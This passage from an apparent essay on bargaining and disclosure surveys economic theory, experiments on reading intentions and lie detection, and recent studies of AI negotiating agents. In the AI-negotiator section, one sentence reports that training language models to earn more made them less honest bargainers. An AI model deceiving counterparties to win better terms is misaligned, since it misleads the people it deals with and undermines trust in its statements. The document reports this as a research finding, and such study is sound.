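Bob might choose to prove how much the machine is worth to him, for instance by showing his accounts. Suppose Ann's cost is zero and the price is always half her estimate of that value. If no buyer proves anything, she estimates $500 and charges $250. Buyers with values below $500 then prove them to pay less. Ann now takes silence to mean a value above $500, so she estimates $750 and charges $375, and buyers with values below $750 want to prove theirs too. This continues until she assumes that anyone who stays silent has the highest possible value.

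Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument, known as unravelling, in 1981. It requires only that people can't fake the proof, and nobody has to force them to provide it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) reviews the cases where it fails.

If proving his value costs Bob $50, unravelling stops at $800, and buyers with higher values stay silent. Ann then estimates silent buyers' value at $900 and charges them $450, which is what a buyer with a value of $800 would pay in total if he proved it. Unravelling also stops early if Ann is unsure whether the buyer has any proof. If half of all buyers have none, silence is weaker evidence of a high value, and buyers with proof of a value above about $586 can stay silent because Ann can't distinguish them from buyers without proof.

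Unravelling also never starts if Ann makes a final offer and charges Bob whatever value he reveals. A buyer who proves that his value is $400 pays $400, so he gains nothing. A vaguer proof would help him. Without any proof, Ann asks for $500. Suppose a bank will certify only that a buyer's value is below $500, and everyone who can get this letter shows it. Ann then does best to charge buyers with the letter $250 and still charge the others $500. Buyers with values between $250 and $500 now buy the machine, Ann's average revenue rises from $250 to $312.50, and nobody is worse off.

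Sometimes a party can't prove a helpful fact without revealing a harmful one. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries that dispute a territory. Suppose the territory is worth 100, each side would lose 10 by going to war, and the first country proposes a division. The second country would win a war 80 percent of the time if its army is strong and 40 percent if it is weak, so it will accept an offer of at least 70 if strong and at least 30 if weak. The first country thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the second's army is strong. The first country would get 58 on average by offering 30 and only 30 by offering 70, so it offers 30, and they fight if the second's army is strong.

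Inspectors could verify the strength of the second country's army, but they would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. If the first country launched a surprise attack on the weak site, it would gain 10 and the second country would lose 20. If it attacked the other site, it would lose 15. The first country would not attack on a guess, but it would after an inspection. If the second country is strong, letting the inspectors in would leave it with 50, less than the 70 it expects from war, so it keeps them out and fights.

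### Disclosure on condition

The second country would let the inspectors in if it knew that the first would not exploit what they found. DiGiovanni and Clifton allow for this by extending commitment games. In these games, each party chooses a device that sets its actions based on the other party's device, much as programs do in a program equilibrium. In their version, the device also determines whether to reveal its owner's private information.

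The second country can choose a device that admits the inspectors only if the first country's device will offer 75 to a strong army and 30 to a weak one, and will never attack the weak point. If the army is strong, the first country then gets 25 instead of the 10 it would get by fighting, and the second gets 75 instead of 70. If the first country chooses any other device, it learns nothing and the second country's device punishes it.

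This is an instance of a folk theorem. Each type has a minimum payoff, the most it can secure if the others punish it without revealing their private information to it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that any feasible payoffs that give every type at least its minimum are possible in equilibrium, including efficient ones. Secrecy matters because someone who breaks the arrangement could use the others' information to soften the punishment. Françoise Forges proved a similar theorem in 2013 for devices that can't disclose anything. In her version, the outcome must also give nobody a reason to misreport their type, and this requirement prevents some of Ann and Bob's trades.

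With conditional disclosure, Ann and Bob can each choose a device that reveals Ann's cost or Bob's value only to a device committed to trading at the midpoint of the two. They then make every worthwhile trade and average $83 each. But any seller with a cost below about $146 and any buyer with a value above about $854 would do better keeping that number hidden and playing the bidding game. If Ann's cost is zero, for example, she averages $281 in the bidding game and $250 with disclosure. Such people have reason to oppose adopting the devices, but once everyone else uses them, they go along because refusing means no trade. The theorem also allows prices that strongly favor one side, so the parties still have to agree on a price.

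DiGiovanni and Clifton also adapt Oesterheld's simulating program to this setting, so that the devices needn't be exact copies. With a small probability, each program discloses and keeps to the agreement without completing its checks on the others, and a shared random signal makes all the programs do this at the same time. A cheat can exploit this slightly. If the probability is 1 percent, the cheat can gain at most about 2 percent of the highest payoff in the game.

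The theorem assumes that a disclosed type is always the true one and that each side can verify the other's device. With programs, reading the shared code may also expose the private information before any condition has been met. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private facts in separate modules. They also suggest putting copies of both agents in a sealed box, where they inspect each other fully but can report only what the devices permit. They say neither human institutions nor AI systems yet have the transparency and commitment this requires.

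*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian et al., 2025) objects that it may be impractical to make agents reveal their strategies or source code. In its alternative, each agent proposes only its own next action. All the agents see the proposals, which become binding if every agent accepts them. This makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But all the agents in the model observe the same state of the world, so the model doesn't address hidden reservation prices.

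### Measuring values directly

A bank can certify someone's budget but not how much they want something. In *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem*, Krajbich, Camerer and colleagues (2009) tried to infer this from brain scans. They studied public goods, which everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they paid. Economists had already proved an impossibility theorem for public goods similar to Myerson and Satterthwaite's.

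Ten people each lay in a brain scanner and learned how much a project was worth to them, either $0 to $2 (low) or $8 to $10 (high). The project cost $5 per group member and went ahead if the reported values covered the cost. A program classified each person's value as low or high from their brain activity, and the person also reported which it was. People paid more tax if their report and the program's classification disagreed.

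Under such rules, even a poor reading can make honesty more profitable than lying. If the program is right 60 percent of the time, its classification conflicts with an honest person's statement 40 percent of the time and with a liar's 60 percent of the time. A $5 penalty for each mismatch then costs the liar $1 more on average than the honest person, and a larger penalty would deter a more profitable lie. Penalising statements flagged as false works on the same principle.

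People told the truth almost every time, and the groups achieved 93 percent of the gains possible with full information. The best rules without scans would have achieved 23 percent in theory. The program was right only 56 percent of the time, but the experimenters had told people to expect 60 percent, and they guessed 64. People with high values earn more by being honest only if the accuracy is above 55 percent, and people with high and low values can both expect to gain by taking part only if it is above 60. The result therefore depended on people believing the program was slightly more accurate than it was. The experimenters had also assigned the values, so the program only had to detect whether someone had just seen a large or a small number.

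These readings went into a tax formula that everyone knew in advance. A seller who had them could have used them to raise her price. Krajbich and colleagues suggest that pupil dilation, which a counterpart could observe much more easily, might also work as a signal.

Bargainers' response times already reveal something about what they would accept. Konovalov and Krajbich (2023), in *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*, found that buyers took longer to reject an offer when rejecting it meant giving up more. A slow refusal therefore suggests that the buyer might pay a little more, so buyers have a reason to control their timing. According to *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information* (2025), buyers and sellers on eBay take hours longer to accept bad offers and to reject good ones.

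### What AI negotiators give away

People who let an AI agent bargain for them usually have to tell it something about what they would accept. In one test from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), the agent is selling a used car for $15,000 and must hide that the owner would take $12,000. The buyer opens by asking for the lowest price.

An agent can leak this information without stating it. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had AI agents shop for headphones on behalf of imaginary customers whose spending limits ranged from $50 to $500. Some agents received a confidential budget, and others only a description of the customer, such as a consultant who takes long flights. Another model read the conversations and estimated each customer's limit. For each $100 increase in the limit, the model's estimate rose by about $100 on average if the agent had a description, but by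 only $21 if it had a confidential budget. Removing every mention of the customer's job, lifestyle and finances from the conversations did little to hide the limit, because the agent's questions and choices still fitted the customer. Because the customers were imaginary, the study shows only that one model can recover the spending level a description was written to suggest.

The pattern of offers can also reveal a negotiator's limit. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a $3,000 budget that offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. In 3,000 simulated negotiations, prediction programs estimated the limit to within 5 percent of the scale about 82 to 83 percent of the time. Adding random noise to the offers cut this to between 33 and 40 percent, and the share of negotiations that succeeded fell from 97 to 90 percent. But the offers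 followed a formula that ends exactly at the limit, which makes the limit unusually easy to infer. Also, the prediction programs tested on noisy offers had trained only on offers without noise.

Whether revealing a reservation price hurts a bargainer depends on what the other side can do with the information. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had copies of five language models bargain over groceries for up to six rounds, with both sides bidding at once and trading at the midpoint. The side that knew both reservation prices did worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyers got 70 percent of the surplus when only the seller knew both prices, and 32 percent when only the buyer did. The uninformed side made ambitious bids, and the informed side conceded towards them. Neither side could make a final offer, so the informed side couldn't use the other's limit to dictate the price.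 Training the models to earn more made them better bargainers but less honest, so informed models may not keep conceding this way. Nearly all the negotiations ended in a deal, which is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem because the buyer's and seller's possible values never overlapped.

When an agent can make a final offer, the results are closer to theory. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten models, each bargaining with a copy of itself. In the shortest version, one side names a price and the other accepts or refuses. When GPT-5.1 sellers made the offer, they got 69 percent of the surplus in completed deals if both sides knew only that a profitable price existed, and 97 percent if both knew the exact values. When the buyer made the offer, the same change in information cut the sellers' share from 27 percent to 0.4 percent. Giving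 the exact values to the seller alone raised sellers' gains in all ten models when the seller made the offer, but didn't help sellers in nine of the ten when the buyer made it.

Longer bargaining made the division more even for several models, including Claude Opus 5.5, but not for all. With six messages and full information, Grok 4.7 sellers still got 99 percent when they started and 17 percent when the buyer started.

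Full information sometimes prevented trades that would have happened if values had been hidden. Erdogan and colleagues also ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 95 percent of the possible gains when the agents knew only how the others ranked. When they knew everyone's exact values, sellers asked for more, buyers offered less, and the share fell to 64 percent. Readable values remove the obstacle in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, but the parties can still make incompatible demands, as in the demand game.

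The same information was more useful when a mediator had it. In a separate task, two agents traded goods. When they negotiated directly, four models achieved more if each agent knew only how the other ranked the goods than if it knew the other's exact values. Erdogan and colleagues then told a third copy of the model to maximise the total gain by proposing a trade, which both agents could accept or refuse. With exact values, this mediator came close to the best possible result.

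## How well people's intentions can be read

Most of the results so far depend on an assumed probability that one party reads the other correctly. Researchers have usually measured this accuracy by letting strangers talk, having them play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and checking how well each predicted the other's choice. People generally do only slightly better than chance.

### Predicting cooperation after a conversation

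Robert Frank holds that honest feelings are visible and hard to fake. In 1993 he ran the best-known of these experiments with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan. They had 99 students talk in groups of three for 30 minutes. The students knew they would then each play a Prisoner's Dilemma with the other two, and they could make unenforced promises. A player earned $3 for defecting against a cooperator, $2 for mutual cooperation, $1 for mutual defection and nothing for cooperating with a defector.

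Each student also predicted what the other two would do. About four-fifths of the players they expected to cooperate did, compared with about three-quarters of all players. Nearly three-fifths of those they expected to defect did, compared with about a quarter overall. According to Bachi and colleagues, predictions were less accurate and cooperation was rarer when the conversation lasted only 10 minutes.

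*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) reports three experiments similar to Frank's and combines their results with those of his experiment and two replications, one by Jeannette Brosig and one by Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt. In all six, players knew about the game before they talked, so anyone who planned to defect had a reason to hide it. The stakes were never more than a few dollars a game. The paper measures accuracy with an odds ratio, which divides the odds that a reader predicts cooperation from someone who cooperates by the odds that a reader predicts it from someone who defects. A ratio of 1 means the predictions are no better than chance.

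| Experiment | Players | Conversation | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 143 | 10 minutes in pairs | 2.6 | 1.7 to 4.0 |
| Sparks and colleagues, first | 60 | 25 minutes in threes or fours | 0.9 | 0.5 to 1.7 |
| Sparks and colleagues, second | 84 | 30 minutes in threes | 2.2 | 1.0 to 4.6 |
| Sparks and colleagues, third | 158 | 10 to 20 minutes in pairs or threes | 4.0 | 1.7 to 9.5 |
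| All six combined | 702 | | 2.2 | 1.3 to 3.6 |

Brosig's players read each other fairly well after 10 minutes, so half an hour isn't essential. Sparks and colleagues suspect that group size matters more, since the one experiment that found no accuracy had the largest groups. Knowing the other person may help, but the evidence is limited. The few pairs in Brosig's experiment who already knew each other predicted every choice correctly, while acquaintances in the first experiment by Sparks and colleagues did no better than chance.

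These figures leave out players who announced that they would defect. Their partners always believed them, which was reasonable because nobody who planned to cooperate would gain by claiming they would defect.

### When the game comes as a surprise

Players who know about the game can question each other about it, so some of their success at predicting each other's choices may come from judging promises rather than character. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) prevented this in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* by telling 105 students about the game only after they had chatted in groups of three for 10 minutes. Each player could keep $3 or give it to the other player, doubling its value. Two-thirds of the choices were cooperative. The students then guessed how the other two in their group had played, earning $1 for each correct guess. Two other groups guessed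 after watching the conversations on video.

| Who guessed | Guesses | Correct | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player on the receiving end | 206 | 109 | 108 |
| The third person in the conversation | 206 | 112 | 117 |
| Video viewers who learned of the game afterwards | 409 | 228 | 210 |
| Video viewers who knew of the game beforehand | 411 | 213 | 207 |

Only the viewers who learned of the game afterwards came close to beating chance. Players guessed correctly 53 percent of the time, but would have been right 66 percent of the time if they had ignored the conversation and always guessed "cooperate". In 87 percent of cases, they guessed that the other person had made the same choice as they had. Likewise, about 84 percent of Frank's subjects chose the act they predicted from their partner. People may be responding to what they read in each other, or they may be assuming that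 others are like themselves. The second explanation is more likely in Manson and colleagues' experiment, because the players chose before they guessed.

An earlier experiment by David DeSteno and colleagues found that strangers who often crossed their arms, leaned back, or touched their hands and face were less generous afterwards. Manson and colleagues counted the same gestures and found that they predicted nothing.

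Faces alone reveal little. Schniter and Shields (2024), in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, filmed 94 students just before they chose whether to split $10 with a partner or try to take it all. They then paid 422 people around the world to guess the choices. Some guessers saw a silent clip of two or three seconds, some a photograph, some only the player's gender and some only an identification number. Guessers did no better with clips than with photographs, and no better with photographs than with gender alone. Women split 86 percent of the time and men 61 percent, so gender may account for much of what guessers learned from a photograph. Lohse, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano (2024), who also tested photographs, called the role of facial cues "limited and nuanced".

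Gender isn't a dependable guide either. *(Mis)perceiving cooperativeness* (Rossetti, Hilbe and Hauser, 2022) reviewed this research and found that people consistently expect women to be more cooperative, although the real difference varies from game to game. People also expect attractive partners to be more cooperative, without good reason. They are much better at using someone's past behaviour. Schniter and Shields's guessers, for example, improved once they learned how each player had acted in an earlier round. A bargainer who wants to know whether someone keeps promises should therefore consider that person's record before their appearance.

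### Why talking helps

David Sally found that communication raised cooperation by roughly 40 percent across 37 experiments. People may have been reading each other's intentions, but they may also have grown to like each other or felt bound by promises. Simin He, Theo Offerman and Jeroen van de Ven tried to separate these effects in an experiment where communication raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. They attributed 41 of those points, about three-quarters, to players recognising whether the other was a cooperative type and acting accordingly. The other 15 points came from promises that people didn't want to break, and they found no sign that talking helped by making the players feel closer.

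This supports Bachi and colleagues' suggestion that real conversation differs from cheap talk because people learn something about each other that the speaker doesn't fully control. Rossetti and colleagues describe the study as ruling out promises, but that goes too far, since the published version, *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, still calls commitment an important factor.

### Promises on television

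Few laboratories can offer enough money to tempt someone who would be honest over $3, but television shows can. In the British show *Golden Balls*, two contestants talked about a jackpot and then each secretly chose to split or steal it. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that person took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. In *Split or Steal?*, van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) report that jackpots averaged more than $20,000. They found that contestants split less often when the stakes were higher, but still split about half the time when the stakes were large.

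Bachi and colleagues report data from another show of this kind, where 42 percent of contestants cooperated. Both contestants cooperated in 21 percent of games, compared with the 17.6 percent expected if their choices had been unrelated. This is a correlation of only 0.14, even though the contestants had talked for several minutes.

Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2010), in *Promises and cooperation*, found that contestants who volunteered a promise to share were more likely to share, but promises made at the host's request did not predict whether they would. This makes sense if nearly everyone says yes when asked, because the answer then doesn't distinguish honest contestants from dishonest ones. A promise is more informative when the contestant could have stayed silent without attracting attention.

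The wording of a promise also helps predict whether someone will cooperate. Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019), in *Malleable Lies*, sorted statements made on *Golden Balls* by whether they were explicit and whether they were unconditional. "I will split" is both, while "I'd like us both to go home happy" only implies a promise, and "I'll split if you will" is conditional. Contestants who made implicit or conditional statements were less likely to cooperate. Many defectors apparently dislike telling a flat lie and choose words they can later defend as true. Because of this discomfort, an explicit promise can work as a costly signal even though it costs no money, but it stops working if enough people are comfortable lying.

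Viewers can partly predict who will cooperate. In another study, *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, Belot and colleagues showed such games to people in a laboratory and asked how likely each contestant was to cooperate. The viewers correctly expected more cooperation from contestants who volunteered a promise. But the probability they gave averaged only 7 percentage points higher for contestants who cooperated than for those who defected.

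### Catching lies

Lie detection is a separate skill from reading intentions, because a lie may be about a type, such as a reservation price, rather than about what someone will do. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) combined results from about 25,000 people who judged statements without equipment or special help. They were right 54 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They correctly identified 61 percent of true statements but only 47 percent of lies.

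Such a judgment is of little use. If a statement is as likely to be false as true, someone's verdict that it is a lie should raise the listener's estimate that it is one only from 50 to 55 percent, because people also call 39 percent of true statements lies. In the model of the contractor who exaggerates his skill, a detector that caught 4 percent of lies and never flagged a true statement could keep him honest. But a client who expected honesty and relied on an ordinary person's judgment would treat every flag as a mistake, much as Bagwell's follower ignores an unexpected move, so the judgment would not deter the contractor from exaggerating.

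Instruments can pick up more than an unaided listener does. In *Pinocchio's Pupil*, Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010) tracked the eyes of senders who knew a number and could gain by exaggerating it to a receiver. The more the senders exaggerated, the more their pupils widened. The researchers could use the messages and what the senders had looked at to work out the true number about twice as often as the theory of cheap talk predicts. Receivers with this information would have earned 16 to 21 percent more. But the researchers calculated this gain afterwards, and the senders didn't expect the receiver to use their eye movements against them.

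Machines can also look for a motive to lie. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. The players had marked which of their own messages were lies, and about one in twenty were. The paper's detector uses the part of Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program, that estimates how good a position is for each player. When one player proposes a joint move, the detector calculates how much the recipient would gain if the offer was sincere, how much the recipient would lose if the proposer betrayed him, and how much the proposer would gain if the recipient went along with the proposal. It combines these figures with the wording of the message.

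| Judge | Lies caught | Share of accusations that were right |
|---|---|---|
| The players themselves | 20% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model | 55% | 10% |
| The detector | 24% | 95% |

The detector and the language model judged 1,000 messages that included 80 lies, so random accusations would have been right 8 percent of the time. The language model hardly improved on that, because it also flagged 412 of the 920 true messages as lies. It was small even by 2025 standards, so this result is weak evidence of what current models could do. The detector made only one false accusation. On a larger set of games, where reviewers compared promises with the moves that followed, 73 percent of its accusations were right.

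The detector catches 24 percent of lies, far below the 4/7 that the dealer's customers needed to gain anything from detection. The dealer could respond to such a detector by lying more often. The Diplomacy players had no reason to respond because nobody was using the detector during their games, and its accuracy might fall if they knew about it. Its advantage over human players was that its accusations, though rare, were nearly always worth acting on.

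Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy, in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (2023), showed people conversations from the television show *Golden Balls*. The viewers had only a limited ability to predict which contestants would steal, and algorithms again did significantly better. The viewers could also see the algorithm's warnings, but relied on them less if they had already watched the video and formed an opinion.

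### What this accuracy is enough for

The combined odds ratio of 2.2 corresponds to correctly identifying about 60 percent of cooperators and 60 percent of defectors. This accuracy is easily enough to make honesty worthwhile for Parfit's traveller, for whom the break-even point is just over 50 percent. It also exceeds the five-ninths at which Ann should demand 9 instead of 5 from someone who acts on his forecasts. But it is below the three-quarters in Brams and Kilgour's account of Iran, and far below the 92 percent needed for bold driving in a game of Chicken with a disastrous crash.

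The driver who has to act on her reading of a traveller's intentions does less well. If half of all travellers would pay $1,000 and she reads them correctly 60 percent of the time, she can expect $600 from a traveller who looks honest, which just covers the cost of the trip.

The one-third threshold for full cooperation in Bachi and colleagues' model can't be compared directly with a success rate of 60 percent. In that model, a player either learns the other's whole strategy or knows that he has learned nothing. A reader could be right 60 percent of the time by learning the truth in one case out of five and tossing a coin in the rest. His reading probability would then be only 20 percent, which is below the threshold. Even that figure overstates his ability, because, unlike a player in the model, he can't tell which of his answers are guesses. Sparks and colleagues did find some evidence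 that players were more confident when they were right, which would help them tell the difference.

Guessing what someone will do also reveals less than learning their strategy. Bob may correctly guess that Ann will cooperate without knowing whether she would do so with anyone or only with people she trusts. He could safely defect if she cooperates with everyone, but not if her choice depends on what she reads in him.

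We can compare the two kinds of evidence by asking how much Ann would lose by planning to defect. Suppose Bob cooperates whenever he expects her to. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the one-third threshold means that planning to defect leaves Ann worse off only if it lowers Bob's chance of cooperating by at least 33 percentage points. If he correctly identifies 60 percent of cooperators and 60 percent of defectors, he cooperates with 60 percent of cooperators and 40 percent of defectors, a difference of only 20 points. That is the largest difference possible with the same odds ratio. With an odds ratio of 4, as in the third experiment by Sparks and colleagues, the largest difference would just reach 33 points, but players in that experiment also knew that their choices would be revealed.

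With the payoffs in Frank's experiment, the difference would have to be 50 points. About three-quarters of his students cooperated anyway, so a realistic fear of being read can't be the whole explanation, but they may have had an exaggerated fear. In Capraro and Halpern's theory, Ann's choice depends on how likely she thinks Bob is to notice, and people overestimate this. In *The Illusion of Transparency*, Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec (1998) had people tell lies in front of a small group. The liars expected about half of the others to catch them, but only about a quarter did. Such an overestimate could keep Ann honest even with someone who can barely read her intentions.

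Weak readings can also matter if people would feel guilty about cheating a cooperator. In the earlier example with guilt, Ann should cooperate if she is more than two-thirds sure that Bob will. Suppose 60 percent of people in his position would cooperate. A favourable reading that is right 60 percent of the time then raises her estimate to 69 percent, just above the threshold. If only half would cooperate, the same reading raises her estimate to 60 percent, which is too low. So a short conversation can lead people to cooperate if they were already close to trusting each other, but it can't create trust where most people defect.

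Weak readings are more useful to people who trust selectively. Someone who judges 60 percent of each kind correctly trusts 60 percent of cooperators and 40 percent of defectors, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. If he trusted only the most convincing fifth of cooperators, about one defector in ten would fool him, given an odds ratio of 2.2. The ratio would then be nearly 2 to 1, enough for Gauthier's constrained maximisers to do better than straightforward ones at these payoffs, provided slightly more than half the population were constrained. However, most honest people would turn each other away.

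### How people respond to being read

People who expect others to read them may change what they show. The simplest way is masking, or hiding a plan to defect behind the manner of a cooperator. Frank argued that people will put more effort into scrutiny when cheats do more damage. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* applies the same reasoning to cheats, who could be expected to put more effort into seeming honest when they have more to gain. Either side might gain an advantage, or the two might stay evenly matched. Manson and colleagues found a hint of successful masking. After allowing for players' own choices, they found that players expected more cooperation from people who scored higher on a test for callous and manipulative traits.

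People can sometimes mask their intentions without putting on an act. Wongkamjan and colleagues' detector missed 61 lies, 41 of which contained no definite proposal, so in those cases the detector had no moves to evaluate. A liar who knew this could keep his offers vague, as contestants on *Golden Balls* did for other reasons.

Some people make a show of not calculating what helping others would cost them. Rossetti and colleagues describe an experiment by Jillian Jordan and colleagues in which participants could check this cost before agreeing to help. Observers trusted those who didn't check, and were right to. But participants checked more often when they could do it secretly, which suggests that some of the apparent indifference to cost was meant to impress observers. Even so, not checking was still evidence that a participant could be trusted.

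Becoming unpredictable makes sense when one side's gain is the other's loss. Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, studied where professional tennis players aimed their serves. Servers won about as often on the left as on the right, as the theory requires if the receiver can't gain by anticipating either side. But they switched sides too often for their choices to be random, so even experts left a pattern that a careful opponent might use. When the parties share an interest, unpredictability can be a mistake. The leaders in Huck and Müller's experiment gained by becoming more predictable, and most learned to do so.

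A bargainer can also send someone else. A delegate who doesn't know the lowest acceptable price can't reveal it by blushing, and Bachi and colleagues note that delegation can produce cooperation if the other side can see the delegate's contract. But delegation may spare people the discomfort that makes their lies visible or keeps them from lying at all. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but fewer than one in five were honest when they could instead give a machine a general goal, such as maximising profit. They never had to state a false number or tell the machine to do so. If explicit promises on television are informative because lying feels bad, a promise passed on by a delegate should be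 less informative.

The last response is to believe one's own story. William von Hippel and Robert Trivers argued in *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011) that people deceive themselves to deceive others. A liar has to keep two versions of the facts in mind and may show the strain. Someone who believes what he says has no lie to conceal, and he may be punished less if his claim turns out to be false.

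Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested this idea in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), in two experiments with a total of 688 participants. After a difficult test, they told half the participants that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Everyone then privately estimated their own performance before the conversations took place. Those who expected to have to persuade someone were significantly more overconfident. The researchers also gave participants partly random feedback, which made some more confident than others by chance. These participants were more persuasive.

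This is good evidence that people inflate their beliefs when doing so helps them persuade others, and that this works. But those beliefs were about how well they had done on a test, which is a fixed fact like a bargainer's type. It is less certain whether people deceive themselves in the same way about what they will do later. If they do, lie detectors will miss some travellers who won't pay. A driver who judged travellers by how they had treated earlier drivers would be harder to fool.
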